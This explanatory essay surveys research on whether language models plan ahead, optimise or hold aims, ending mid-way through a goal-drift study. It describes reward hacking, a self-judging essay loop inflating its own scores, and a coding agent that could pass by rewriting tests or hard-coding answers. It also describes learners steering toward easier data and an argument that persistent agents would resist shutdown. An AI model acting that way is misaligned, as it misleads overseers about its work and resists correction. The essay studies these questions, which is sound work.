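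The two studies may disagree about couplets because they used different tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while they compared the two contexts, so it had a strong cue in both. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, leaving only the words in the middle as a cue, which makes small effects easier to detect. But their result could also have a simpler cause, because a steering vector that averages many lines ending in "-ight" may carry their typical subjects as well as their sound, and a line about brightness tends to end in "light" anyway.

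Ma and Rui looked for where models store the rhyme. Using probes, they could decode it at the line break in the largest Qwen3, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 models. They then patched in activations from a first line with a different ending, such as "fear" instead of "fright", at either the rhyme word or the line break. The table gives the share of second lines that rhymed with the new ending when Ma and Rui patched all layers at once.

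| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion weights | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

Only the largest Gemma model used the rhyme information at the line break, although the probes had found it in the largest Qwen and Llama models too. The others took the rhyme from the word "fright" itself. A model can do that when it is about to write the rhyming word, so the effect of changing "fright" doesn't show that the model planned ahead. In the largest Gemma model, five attention heads accounted for most of the transfer of information from the rhyme word to the line break. The patching experiments used only five pairs of first lines, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

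Size alone doesn't explain this pattern, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma model. Maar and colleagues also steered the rhyme effectively at the line break in a Gemma 2 model with only 9 billion weights. Training models to follow instructions may also matter, because their planning measures were generally higher for models with this training than for the corresponding base models.

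Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason why planning might emerge late in models trained to predict text. If the model fails to predict "an" during training, the training text still contains "an", and the model can then predict "accountant" without having planned for it. They expect more pressure to plan when a model trains on its own writing and has to continue from its own mistakes.

### Do any of these networks compare futures?

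The best evidence that trained networks compare options comes from games. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended Jenner and colleagues' work on Leela. He found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although how far it looks depends heavily on the position. He also reports evidence that it considers several sequences of moves, which is closer to search than what the earlier work had shown. To meet the full definition, the network would also have to score those sequences and use the scores to choose.

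*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes earlier probing work on a Sokoban-playing network. That work suggests, from qualitative observations of how the plan develops, that the network runs a bidirectional search, working forwards from the present position and backwards from the goal until the two searches meet. The later paper, *Path Channels*, tries to trace the algorithm through the network's components.

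Claude 3.5 Haiku had two candidate words active at the line break, "rabbit" and "habit", and it ended the line with "habit" when researchers suppressed "rabbit". "Rabbit" may have been stronger simply because the first line mentions a carrot, although the result looks like a ranking of alternatives. The experiment gives no sign that the model drafted a line for each word and judged which was better. To show that, researchers would need to find a score attached to each possible line, change one score, and see the model switch to the other line.

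So far, the language-model studies suggest separate mechanisms for different tasks, not the general look-ahead routine that the 2020 contributor had in mind. In Gemma 2, Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry rhyme information contribute little when the model chooses between "a" and "an" in answers to questions. Hanna and Ameisen also found different circuits for different tasks, and think models learn to plan piecemeal, starting where planning reduces the loss most.

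## Does a text predictor have an aim of its own?

A model that prepares a rhyme one line ahead may have no aim beyond that couplet. If it had a more general aim, the obvious candidate would be accurate prediction, since training improves it. A model with this aim might act to make its predictions more accurate, for instance by steering a conversation towards phrases that are easy to continue, which a model that merely predicts well would have no reason to do.

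### What a training signal leaves behind

Alex Turner made the general argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay on reinforcement learning. After a reward, the trainer adjusts the network so that the computations that led to the reward become more likely to run again. This doesn't in itself give the network any thoughts about reward. Turner thinks the common assumption that a system trained on reward will come to want reward confuses the cause of the system's habits with their purpose.

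Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the robot's network is processing rubbish and bins, so the button strengthens habits that concern rubbish. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it has no established habit of acting to get the button pressed.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward in training need not produce systems that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. The maze with the red doors is an example. Turner would call a system a reward optimiser only if it reliably chose the reward when it could either get the reward or finish the task, but not both.

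Turner's argument was about one family of reinforcement-learning methods. He later conceded that language models already have a concept of reward before they are trained on it, which makes them more likely to learn to seek it. The argument applies more directly to a base model, because only the training process uses the loss, which never appears in the model's context. The model also never gets a choice between a lower loss and something else, so a low loss shows that it predicts well but not that it would choose to. A particular network might still have come to seek low loss.

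### The model as a law of physics

In September 2022 janus, who also co-wrote *Searching for Search*, proposed that models like GPT-3 are simulators, comparable to the laws of physics. The same laws govern the pen of a student who fails an exam and the pen of one who passes, and the result reflects on the student rather than on physics. Similarly, a model with the same weights can write a wrong answer in one context and a right one in another. On this account, the characters in the text, which janus calls simulacra, have the goals and the knowledge, and the model is the rule by which the text continues.

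This explains some behaviour that would be odd in an agent. The model will write two characters in the same scene who want opposite things. It may let a villain's plan fail because such plans usually fail in stories, or drop both characters when the scene changes. janus claims more generally that a predictor can simulate agents with any objective and any level of competence up to its own, and calls this the "prediction orthogonality thesis". A better predictor doesn't necessarily write more competent characters, since predicting a poor chess player means writing poor moves.

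A rival view is that GPT is an agent that cares only about predicting text or playing roles. janus argued that, if so, we should expect it to steer towards easier text, try to become a better predictor and resist being switched off. Training on existing text doesn't encourage these behaviours, because the model's outputs have no consequences during that training that the trainer could reinforce.

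janus limited the claim to models that have learned the prediction objective and nothing else. But whether training produces such a model is part of what is in dispute. If a network did come to care about the consequences of its text, janus saw no particular reason to think it would care about prediction.

One critic thought the word "simulator" misleading because it suggests that the model predicts a text by running the process that wrote it forward in time. Some texts can't be predicted that way. An example is a web page that gives a text's hash before the text itself. A hash is a short code that anyone can quickly compute from a text but that is practically impossible to reverse. The page's author already had the text, but the model has to predict it from the hash.

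Defenders replied that the critic had taken the claim too literally. On their reading, the text itself moves forward, according to rules the network has learned about how texts continue. One user who tried a model without a chat interface found that it followed a quotation with a list of quotations from other people, and an article with a publication date and a copyright notice. This looks like the continuation of a web page, not like one imagined person talking. But the milder reading is compatible with both a large collection of heuristics and an inner search, so we learn very little from it about what happens inside the network.

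### Harder than writing the text

In 2023 Yudkowsky objected to calling these models simulators or imitators, because they are trained to predict. He imagined a list on the internet in which each entry gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes, such as "8,633, 89, 97". The writer only had to multiply 89 by 97, but a model that sees the product first has to factorise 8,633 to predict the next number. Suppose each number is one token. A model that ignored the product and gave equal probability to each of the 21 two-digit primes would have a surprise of about 3.04 nats at the token 89, while a model that could factorise would have almost none.

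Yudkowsky argued that a predictor may need more ability than the person it predicts, though he didn't expect GPT to factorise very large numbers. Scientists write the results section of a paper after running the experiment, while a model has to guess the results. People make mistakes without effort, but predicting those mistakes takes close knowledge of the person. He concluded that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if a system that solved it thought like one.

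A commenter replied that we can infer little about a system that does a task imperfectly from how hard the task is to do perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who reveals an encrypted move in advance, perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but winning a third of the games takes no skill. Another commenter pointed out that human brains also try to predict their sensory input, a task with no upper limit either. Some people even try to predict lottery numbers, but we learn nothing from this about how they think. What a limited system learns depends on which improvements are easy enough to find.

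The first commenter also suggested a test in which a model predicts how a news story will turn out, and then predicts what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the same story. If the second method gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps that people take. The commenter expected each method to do better in some ways.

Yudkowsky's argument is mainly about how capable and how different from humans a predictor could become. It gives no reason to think that the model wants to predict. Training would preserve a factorising routine because it lowers the loss, but the routine itself need only operate on numbers.

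### The job and the species

Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) makes a similar distinction by comparing models with people. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction. According to predictive coding, a leading theory in neuroscience, the brain then learns largely by predicting what its senses will report next and correcting its errors. Yet someone doing arithmetic is thinking about steps such as carrying the one, not about reproduction or the next sensation. Alexander argues that AI companies and next-token training likewise explain how a model came to be, but not what its computations are about.

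His best example is a literal next-token prediction task. Researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude predicts the line breaks in a page of text. The network has to track how many characters the current line contains and compare this with the usual width. It represents these counts as positions on curves that twist through six dimensions, and compares them by rotating the curves rather than simply looking up how often a line break follows the last few letters.

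Alexander offers the example as an answer to people who dismiss models as "just" next-token predictors, and it is a good one. But the comparison also weakens the hope that a predictor has no aims. People have aims, and these often differ from what evolution selected for. Alexander mentions a monk who vows celibacy even though his brain evolved to promote reproduction. If models resemble people in this respect, a model could also acquire aims, and those aims might have nothing to do with prediction.

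The comparison with brains doesn't show that a base model has acquired an aim of its own. Brains come with hunger, pain and other drives, while a base model has only been trained to reduce a loss on text. To find out whether it has an aim, we have to look at what it does.

### Changing the prompt

The LessWrong respondent's comparison of AlphaGo with a base model suggests testing whether the model still aims at the same result when the prompt changes.

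A chess program in a bad position still looks for the move that gives it the best chance. A base model trained on many game records should also take account of the result if it appears above the moves. If the heading records a win for White, White should play well enough to win in the continuation, and changing it to a win for Black should make White play worse. One person who gave GPT-3 the opening moves of a game got a run of excellent moves before it began to produce impossible ones. The model seemed to be trying to play well in that context, but a heading about a beginners' tournament would call for beginners' moves.

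If a model had a single stable goal about the world, we would expect some trace of it whatever the opening text. A model with the goal of selling a certain car would mention it even in recipes and love letters. A base model writes an advertisement after one opening and a damning review after another, apparently just as readily. Its text therefore doesn't meet Flint's standard of moving towards a common target from different starting points.

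A target can still exist within one conversation. Suppose the context opens with a salesman who is determined to sell a car. The customer finds it too expensive, so the salesman offers monthly payments. The customer dislikes the colour, so he offers a different one. As long as the opening remains in the context, the text may keep returning to the sale despite these obstacles. The model, the writing software and the context would then form an optimising system in Flint's sense, though a new scene could end it at once.

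If a story opens with a salesman trying to make a sale, an experimenter can test whether a base model continuing the story has that goal by keeping the opening fixed and varying the obstacles to the sale. The model may well do worse on this test than a chess program, because salesmen in stories often fail and the model has learned that too. A different opening would have produced a different goal, but that alone doesn't make the goal unreal.

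Changing the prompt can also miss a goal that appears only in rare contexts, like that of Gao's imaginary digit reader.

The test also cannot rule out the aim that the rival view attributes to GPT, which is to predict accurately. A model with that aim would write an advertisement after one opening and a review after another, just as a chess program makes different moves in different positions. To detect this aim, we need a situation in which a less accurate prediction now would make later predictions more accurate, or in which the model can choose what it will have to predict.

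### When a prediction changes the outcome

Yudkowsky worries that a system trained to predict, say, human preferences will look for ways to make them easier to predict. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope answers that these systems predict but don't want to predict. He compares this to human sight, since people see well without organising their lives around seeing well in the long run. Even when people buy glasses, they usually do so in order to read or drive.

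The worry is most serious when a prediction can affect what happens. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that makes itself come true. The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the term in 1948, gave the example of a bank that fails because people believe it will. A prediction can also be self-refuting, as when a forecast traffic jam doesn't form because drivers heard the forecast and avoided the road.

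Merton's bank shows how a forecaster could gain from its influence. Let p be the announced probability of failure and q the true one. The average loss is

$$L(p,q) = -q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

Suppose a forecaster announces the probability that a bank will fail. If the announced probability is below 50%, customers stay calm and the bank fails 10% of the time. If it is 50% or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails 99% of the time. Forecasts of 10% and 99% are therefore both accurate, but the average log loss is 0.325 for the first and only 0.056 for the second, because a near-certain event is easier to predict. A forecaster that compared the consequences of its announcements to minimise its loss would announce 99%, causing the withdrawals that make the bank almost certain to fail.

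Ordinary training doesn't make this comparison. It takes each outcome as given and moves the forecast towards what happened. If the forecast starts at 10%, the bank fails 10% of the time and the updates cancel out on average, so with small enough steps the forecast stays there. Nothing pushes it towards 99%, where the loss would be lower, because the slope used in training leaves out the forecast's effect on the bank.

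Abram Demski's story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (October 2019) explores self-fulfilling prophecies through characters who argue about a powerful prediction machine. An intern expects the machine to choose among several predictions that would each come true if it made them. A mathematician replies that it only adjusts its outputs to resemble past observations, whereas a system trained on reward would look for the outputs that earn the most reward. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where traders profit from knowing something that others don't. A trader could therefore profit by secretly causing an event that nobody expects.

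Demski later wrote that none of the characters was entirely right and that he was very uncertain. But he agreed with the mathematician that most learning methods don't search for self-fulfilling predictions. They may happen to reach one, or never settle on a prediction. For example, if drivers always did the opposite of the traffic forecast, the forecaster would keep correcting its forecast back and forth.

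Even so, a predictor could produce self-fulfilling predictions without wanting a low loss. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, a reply in the same debate, points out that the predictor doesn't have to know it is a predictor. It may have noticed only that a certain source's forecasts always come true. The predictor then asks what would happen if that source forecast X, revises its own forecast to fit the answer, and repeats this until the forecast stops changing. The resulting prediction may be self-fulfilling because of how the predictor reasons, even if it has no preference for predictable events.

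### Learners that change their own data

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested which learning methods exploit this kind of influence. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve performance, and revealed if the learner would tend to learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is hidden. The learner pursues the incentive if it does what would improve its performance. An incentive can therefore exist without any effect, and a change in the training method can reveal it.

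In the simplest test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, A and B, that both vary around zero. The best prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for B, A stops varying on the next step and becomes easy to predict. If both numbers have a variance of 1, predicting 0 for both gives an average squared error of 2 per step. Always predicting just over 0.5 for B adds about 0.25 to the error on B but removes the error of 1 on A, for a total of about 1.25.

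Gradient descent almost never learned to give up present accuracy for future accuracy, because each step reduced only the present error, and predicting 0.5 made that error worse. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, varying their settings, such as the step size. Some learners happened to predict high values for B, which left them with an easier task, so the method copied them. With large populations, it often produced learners that gave up present accuracy in this way.

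Each learner in this test was a pair of adjustable predictions, with no model of the future or of B's effect on A. The selection process produced the influence on the data, so a system can behave as though it wanted easier data even if nothing inside it could want anything.

In the second test, a learner plays a game against its own previous move. The numbers are its rewards.

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
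|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the present reward by half a point and lowers the next turn's reward by a whole point. The learner's objective included only the present reward, so it should always defect. Simple learners did, but population-based training again often produced cooperation.

Q-learning also cooperated in some runs, even though it involved no outer selection and was set to ignore future rewards. It keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, and in this experiment it took a random action 10% of the time. Because it mostly repeated its last move, it mostly saw cooperation after cooperation, worth 0, and defection after defection, worth −1/2. Its estimate for cooperating could therefore be as high as its estimate for defecting, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

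Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited another. This greatly reduced the problem in both tests, but it didn't work well in their third experiment, a toy news service in which a small network predicts what users will click. Showing users an article increases their interest in its topic, and users who dislike what they see tend to leave. Population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed the users faster, and the audience usually ended up with only one type of user. The researchers built these effects into the toy world, so the experiment shows that the training method can amplify them but doesn't measure how strong they are in a real service.

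### Which kinds of training reward influence

Some networks determine what material they are judged on. In a generative adversarial network, one network, the generator, makes pictures, and another classifies pictures as real or generated. The generator is trained to make pictures that the other network classifies as real. janus described a generator that drew anime characters with their hands always hidden. Hands are hard to draw, so hiding them made a picture more likely to pass as real. A text model trained this way might learn to avoid subjects that would reveal its text as generated.

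| Training arrangement | Can outputs affect later data? | Does training favour outputs that make the task easier? |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction on existing text | No | No |
| Gradient steps on each new outcome, where predictions affect outcomes | Yes | Not usually |
| Copying the learners with the best later results | Yes, if the environment responds | Often |
| Making samples to fool another network | The samples are what it is judged on | Yes |
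| Reward added up over many steps | Yes | Yes, usually by design |

A base model belongs in the first row. Pre-caching can help it predict later tokens, but it can't change what those tokens are.

After training, a model affects its own context because its output becomes part of that context. The small chain of 0s and 1s made its text perfectly predictable by repeating 0 forever. It did this only because the software always chose the most likely digit, so repetitive output is poor evidence that a model aims to make its text predictable.

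Developers may also train a new model on web pages that earlier models wrote. Gradient descent treats these pages as fixed, like any others, so it does not reward a model for having helped to make the web more predictable. Developers could accidentally reward this if they kept building on whichever models predicted new web text best. That would be a slow form of population-based training, though the selection pressure would probably be weak because there would be only a few models to choose from.

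## What changes when the model is trained on reward and run in a loop with tools?

Developers turn a base model into an agent by training it on the results of its own attempts and running it in a loop with tools.

### Training on the model's own attempts

In reward training, the model writes an attempt at a task, and a program or a person scores it. The trainer then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. After an attempt y with reward R, REINFORCE, the simplest method, changes each weight w by the rule

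$$w \leftarrow w + \eta \, R \, \frac{\partial \ln p(y)}{\partial w}$$

The fraction is a slope that shows how raising the weight would change the probability of the same attempt. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the trainer reinforces right answers and makes no change after wrong ones.

Suppose a model either guesses the answer to a sum, which is right 20% of the time, or works it out in writing, which is right 80% of the time. At first it works out only 10% of its answers. A single weight w controls this choice, through the same curve s(w) that gave the probability of an A in the one-weight model. Lucky guesses earn rewards, so the trainer sometimes reinforces guessing, but written working earns rewards more often. With a step size of 1, the weight rises on average by 0.6p(1 − p) per attempt, where p is the probability of working the answer out. After 45 updates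 of this average size, p is above 90% and still rising.

Reward training moves the model towards whatever scores best, even if few people do it. Training on text would not have this effect. If the people who wrote the text worked out 10% of their answers, a model that did the same would have the lowest possible loss.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) describe language models before reinforcement learning as "dynamical systems, but not optimizers". A dynamical system is anything whose state changes according to a rule. In their view, a model acts as an optimiser only if developers train it to. The example shows how reward training can push a model in that direction, but there the training produced only a useful habit. The weights need not represent the reward, as Turner argued about reward in general.

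### Search in the text and around the model

A commenter on the unfinished post about evolution agreed that a feed-forward network can't be much of an optimiser by itself. They thought this hardly mattered, because people run models for many passes in a row, and in a long chain of reasoning a model openly considers several courses of action.

For example, a user might ask for the smallest number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, 3 when divided by 5 and 2 when divided by 7. A model could list the numbers that satisfy the last condition (2, 9, 16, 23 and so on) and test each against the other two. It rejects 2, 9 and 16 because they leave the wrong remainder when divided by 5, then finds that 23 satisfies both conditions. Each forward pass only supplies the next token, but the text contains the candidates, the standard for judging them and the results. If we count the model and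 its context as one system, it fits the 2019 definition of an optimiser quite well.

The written steps might not produce the answer, since a model could compute 23 without them and write them because people usually show their working. Researchers can test this by changing a verdict in the text, such as by marking 16 as correct, and seeing whether the answer changes.

The model can learn this checking without written examples of it. A check that catches mistakes raises the score, so reward training can reinforce it. Hägele and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned to go back and correct errors as they trained with more room for reasoning.

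Software can also search by drawing many answers from the model and keeping the best. If each answer has a 5% chance of being right and a program can recognise a right answer, at least one of 20 answers will be right 64% of the time, and at least one of 100 will be right 99% of the time. The model does the same thing in every attempt, and the software selects among the answers. By Yudkowsky's measure, keeping the best of 32 answers adds about five bits of optimisation, whatever happens inside the network.

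This kind of search depends on a good checker. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones. If 5% of the model's answers are right, about 72% of the accepted ones will be right. On a harder problem, where only one answer in a thousand is right, the figure falls to about 5%. Making more attempts at the harder problem raises the chance that an answer is accepted, but most accepted answers will still be wrong.

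The same problem arises in reward training, where it is called reward hacking. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of methods for learning from rewards, models find shortcuts that earn a high reward without doing the task as its designers intended. The survey attributes this to the difficulty of writing a reward that captures everything people want.

When no checker is available, software can combine several answers instead. Hägele and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini answer each of a set of difficult science questions 320 times, then averaged the answers in groups of up to 32. The random variation between groups fell in proportion to their size, but averaging did not remove errors the model made consistently. They add that averaging is rarely practical for an agent acting in the world, because the agent usually can't undo an action and try again.

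### When the model is also the judge

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) studied a loop in which the same model wrote and judged college application essays. One copy rewrote an essay, then another scored it from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements for the next rewrite. This repeated for five rounds. The researchers started with 23 essays by real applicants and hired 23 people with humanities backgrounds to score the results by the same criteria.

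With GPT-3.5 as both writer and judge, the judge's marks rose well above the human marks, which fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only category in which both kept rising. When the model marked each essay without seeing the earlier drafts and comments, its marks stayed close to the human ones, so it could judge the essays reasonably well, but not when it shared a history with the writer. The gap between the judge's marks and the human marks was no longer statistically significant when the writer and judge saw different amounts of that history, and it was smaller with GPT-4.

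Pan and colleagues also describe an experiment by another team, in which a model repeatedly revised tweets to attract more engagement from simulated readers. The revisions increased engagement but also increased the tweets' toxicity, which the designers had left out of the score.

The weights did not change in either loop, and neither experiment required the model to want high scores. The pressure to score higher came from the setup, which repeatedly fed a score back to a model instructed to improve its work.

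### A coding agent under Flint's test

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a program that fails eight of its 200 automated tests. The agent's software runs the tests and adds the results to the model's context. The model writes a change to the code, the software applies it, and the cycle repeats until all the tests pass. After three rounds, a colleague edits a shared file and breaks eight more tests.

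As a toy calculation, suppose the model fixes half of the failing tests per round on average. The table shows the average number of failing tests for an agent that breaks nothing, an agent that also accidentally breaks one test per round, and the same model called only once.

| Moment | Breaks nothing | Breaks one per round | Called once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| After one round | 4 | 5 | 4 |
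| After three rounds | 1 | 2.8 | 4 |
| Just after the colleague's edit | 9 | 10.8 | 12 |
| Three rounds later | 1.1 | 3.1 | 12 |
| Ten rounds later | 0 | 2 | 12 |

The agent that breaks nothing passes Flint's test, because the system returns to the state in which all tests pass. The weights stay fixed, so each forward pass computes the same function. But the next test report lists the new failures, so the model receives a different context and writes different changes. The files and the context hold the state, just as the room holds the temperature for a thermostat.

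Running a model in a loop doesn't by itself ensure that test failures fall. An agent that fixes a share *a* of the failures and breaks *b* tests per round settles at an average of *b*/*a* failures, which is two for the second agent in the table. If that agent fixed only a tenth of the failures and still broke one test per round, the average would rise from eight towards ten. A base model might repair code badly in a loop, since a log of failed repairs is often followed by more failed repairs. Training on reward for passing tests should raise *a* and lower *b*, so the loop would settle at fewer failures.

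The agent might recover from a renamed function or a missing library, but not from losing access to the files, which would put it outside its basin of attraction. The system also scores high on Flint's other dimensions, because the agent and the program are easy to tell apart and the same weights would produce a different result if given different tests.

However, the target is not exactly what the user wants, because a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers also passes every test. If the agent can edit the tests, it could replace them with ones that always pass. Under Flint's definition, all these states count as reaching the target. If such tricks worked during reward training, that training would have made them more likely.

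### Do long tasks require steady aims?

In 2023 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum argued that an AI system can't become good at long tasks without also becoming more persistent. A large engineering project always runs into unforeseen obstacles, and a system that turned to something else at each one would never finish. The contributor therefore wasn't surprised that the models of the time were bad at long tasks and showed little sign of wanting anything, and expected both to change together.

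The contributor used "wanting" only to describe behaviour that keeps reaching the same outcome despite obstacles. People don't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Flint's definition is similar but applies to the blender and the kitchen together.

The contributor also argued that the steady target need not be the one developers trained for. The example was again human evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who invented birth control. A system that was very good at removing obstacles but had the wrong target would then resist being switched off.

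The contributor conceded that the first part seems almost tautological. With wanting defined this way, any system that reliably completes long tasks wants to complete them. It doesn't follow that the system keeps the same target after the task ends. The coding agent works around many obstacles to passing tests, but its user can give it a different job an hour later. Nor does it follow that an agent will treat every interruption as an obstacle, since developers can also reward it for stopping when told to. The prediction of resistance depends on the second part, for which the contributor offered even less argument.

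Another possible reply is that some of the steadiness can come from outside the network. In the coding example, ordinary software runs the tests after every change and shows the model any failures. A company could do the same for a longer project with a list of tasks and a human manager. The system would then be persistent even if the model alone would soon drift from the task, so long tasks may require a persistent system without requiring a persistent network.

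Hägele and colleagues provide evidence on how models fail at longer tasks. They divide a model's error into bias, which is the same in every attempt, and variance, which differs between attempts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a bias of 4 and no variance, while one that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has no bias and a variance of 16. Both have an average squared error of 16. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. A model that competently pursued the wrong goal would resemble the first.

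Researchers took at least 30 samples per question from several models, on tasks that included science questions and repairs to real software. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Even among answers to the same question, variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer half than in the shorter half, though accuracy was about the same. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

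The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser moving downhill on a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that these networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

These results count against the view that agents fail mainly because they steadily pursue some other goal. They don't show that better models become less reliable. If a model's error falls from 100 to 10 and its variance from 50 to 8, its incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, even though it has become much steadier. The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues worry that consistent errors would dominate if the training objective were badly specified.

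They also argue that systems that optimise a fixed loss are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible dynamical systems. Systems that write grammatical English are probably very rare too, yet training produces them. So the argument is better evidence that a model won't become an optimiser by accident than that developers can't make it one.

### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it has a certain goal. This resembles Yudkowsky's condition for treating something as an optimiser, but gives a number. For a single decision, the measure is

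$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\ln \pi_{\beta}(d \mid s) - \ln \frac{1}{n}\right]$$

MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness". π is the system's actual behaviour, s the situation, d its decision and n the number of options. U gives the value of each outcome. Under the comparison behaviour πβ, the probability of each option is proportional to exp(β × the option's expected value). When β is 0, all options are equally likely, and as β grows, the best option becomes more likely. Apart from this preference, πβ is as random as possible, so the prediction involves no other assumptions about the system.

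In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese, and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. Cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth −1. The best prediction also gives the cheese a probability of 80%, with β equal to ln 2, or about 0.69. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's move is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always avoided it would get the same score, because its behaviour would be equally predictable from the value of cheese. For a series of decisions, the contributions from each decision are added together.

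The measure depends on how difficult the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues tested it on a grid where an agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blew it off course. When they enlarged the goal, a perfect agent's score fell, since reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. When they instead searched for the goal that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest part of the goal and a narrower goal explained that better.

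The measure also depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. A program that always gives the same output in the same situation can get the maximum score for producing that output. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very insightful. For a coding agent, the researcher would have to consider an outcome beyond the text, such as whether the tests pass. A low score may mean only that the researcher considered the wrong outcome.

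A system can also score low because it lacks ability, however hard it tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

$$\frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of its abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

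For example, a model might have to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 cm, and full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm. If the model reaches 16.5 cm, it scores 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its poor measurements allow.

To estimate how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities, the researchers tested it on parts of the task separately. For instance, they asked it to estimate the height of one block from measurements with a typical error of 10%, which it could take any number of times. They then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it did each part as well as it had in the separate tests. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs per task for each number of blocks.

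Most models were less than fully goal-directed on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but it measured each block only once and built a poor tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but did not make it fully goal-directed.

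One of the tasks resembles Flint's test. The models had to build two towers of nearly equal height while the software replaced 20% of their actions with random ones and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. No model did this perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to the performance predicted from their separate abilities. The models' ranking was also similar across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly general property of a model. But the study measured only goals stated in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short may have skipped measurements for that reason.

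An agent may also fail because it has a false picture of its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through mazes of up to 15 by 15 squares that it could see in full as text. They trained probes to reconstruct a map of the maze from the model's internal activations. The maps were blurred but usually put the agent and its goal within about two squares of their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map. Some of these matches could be due to chance, because in an open maze two of the four directions often lead towards the goal.

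The researchers also tried to read the model's next ten moves from its internal numbers. The best probe identified the next move 66% of the time after the model had reasoned in writing, compared with 42% before. The probe predicted sequences of five or more moves better before the reasoning, but even then it got the first five right only 7% of the time. These are signs of a rough plan, but the researchers have not yet shown that the model uses it, because changing the internal numbers altered the moves only when they changed them in all layers at once.

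Things outside the prompt also influenced the model's behaviour. It succeeded every time it needed a key to open a door. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from text about games that keys are worth having.

### How well agents keep to an assigned goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents keep an assigned goal under pressure to pursue another. They placed four models in a simulated investment firm, with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. News articles and emails from simulated colleagues then gave reasons to pursue the other goal, but never ordered the agent to switch. The drift score is the fall in the share of the budget that the agent invested according to its assigned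 goal. If it invested 80% that way without pressure and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. The researchers ran each test 20 times with different random settings.

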